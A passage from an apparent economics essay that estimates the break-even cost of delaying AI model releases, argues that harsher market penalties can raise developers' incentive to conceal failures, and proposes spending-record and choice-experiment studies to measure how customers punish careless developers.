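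$150 million ÷ (0.10 × 0.25) = $6 billion

The table gives the break-even loss for longer delays and for failures that are more likely to become public.

| Delay | 25% become public | 50% become public | All become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 4 weeks | $18 billion | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 12 weeks | $50 billion | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |

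Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on which losses managers count. Alphabet's abnormal loss of about $86 billion after the Gemini images is larger than every figure in the table. If managers treat that as the cost of a failure, even a three-month delay is worthwhile. But the images probably caused only part of that loss, and the shares soon recovered. Developers have paid much smaller amounts. SpaceX had set aside $354 million for legal losses, only partly because of Grok, and that amount would not justify even a one-week delay.

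Growth that investors consider too slow can also lower a company's value about as much as a scandal. Anthropic had grown by 45% in three months, but when news of its third-quarter revenue came out, before its listing, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in its value, according to Mowshowitz. At the later listing price, this would be $60 billion.

Waiting may cost a developer more than the revenue lost in those weeks, because customers spend more each year. Anthropic reports that its typical customer generated about nine times as much revenue as a year earlier. If that growth continued, a customer who signed a $1 million contract with a rival during the delay would be worth $9 million to that rival a year later. But lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the developer also avoids the cost of serving those customers.

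The market gives developers the least incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the worst failures. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company worth $1.5 trillion cannot lose more than that, so if its model did $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 15% of the cost.

Developers' decisions suggest they doubt the fourth premise, at least when they would have to slow down alone. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic supports slowing the most advanced AI only if the whole industry takes part. He also reads its prospectus as saying that it will lose to rivals if it does not use AI to improve its own AI. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a partial exception, but they lasted only weeks and came after a failure.

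### The reward for hiding a failure

Stronger punishment makes secrecy more valuable, even though it seems the obvious remedy. In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers a failure nobody else knows about and would lose $1 billion by disclosing it. If it says nothing, there is a 25% chance that someone finds out, and the cover-up then doubles the loss to $2 billion. The expected cost of silence is 0.25 × $2 billion, or $500 million, so silence saves the developer $500 million on average.

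If market penalties double, disclosure costs $2 billion and an exposed cover-up costs $4 billion, so the expected cost of silence is $1 billion. The developer then saves $1 billion by keeping quiet, twice as much as before. The reward for preventing the failure also doubles.

At a 25% chance of exposure, disclosure is cheaper only if an exposed cover-up costs more than four times as much as an honest report (1 ÷ 0.25 = 4). If the chance rose to 60%, a doubled loss would be enough, because the expected cost of a cover-up would be $1.2 billion (0.6 × $2 billion), compared with $1 billion for disclosure. Protecting employees who report problems is one way to raise that chance. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta strengthen these protections because the company undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement that barred criticism.

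A developer can also avoid bad news by not looking for failures, since it cannot disclose what it never found. Courts and customers tend to treat ignorance more leniently than lying. If the market punished Anthropic for searching its test runs, other developers would learn not to search theirs. Customers who want to encourage care should punish a failure less if the developer found and reported it.

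### A study that could measure the difference

Many businesses buy models from several developers. A cloud company that sells all of these models could see how each customer divides its spending every month. Researchers with access to those records could check whether customers shift spending to other developers after one developer has a visible alignment failure. Comparing developers within the same customer and month would remove the effect of changes in the general mood about AI, which affect all developers.

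Researchers would need to compare how much careless and careful developers lose after similar failures. If a careless developer's share of customers' spending fell from 20% to 17% after a failure, and a careful developer's fell from 20% to 18.5% after a similar one, carelessness would account for 1.5 percentage points of the first developer's loss. Researchers would have to rate how careful each developer was before the failures, using records such as safety staffing and the tests each model passed, so that news of a failure could not influence the rating.

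Researchers would also need some failures to become more widely known than others for reasons unrelated to their severity, which could happen on busy news days. A failure that a journalist reveals on the day of an earthquake gets less attention than the same failure would on a quiet day, and the difference in lost sales would show the effect of publicity. Researchers should leave out failures that developers announced themselves, because a company may choose a busy day on purpose.

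There are again too few cases. If share returns normally vary by 1.5% a day, detecting a difference of half a percentage point between careful and careless developers would take about 72 independent failures in each group. Spending records might vary less than share prices, so fewer failures would be needed, but there are only a handful of leading developers, and failures at the same one are not independent.

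An experiment with people who choose AI suppliers for their companies would be quicker. Researchers could ask them to choose between two imaginary developers that differ at random in price, accuracy, release date, past failures and how openly they reported those failures. If 1,000 participants made one choice each, and half of them saw a developer with a recent failure, researchers could detect a drop of about 6 percentage points in how often participants chose that developer. Because prices would vary too, researchers could also estimate the dollar value of a clean record. Participants would not be spending real money, though, so the results would probably exaggerate how much buyers care about a developer's record.
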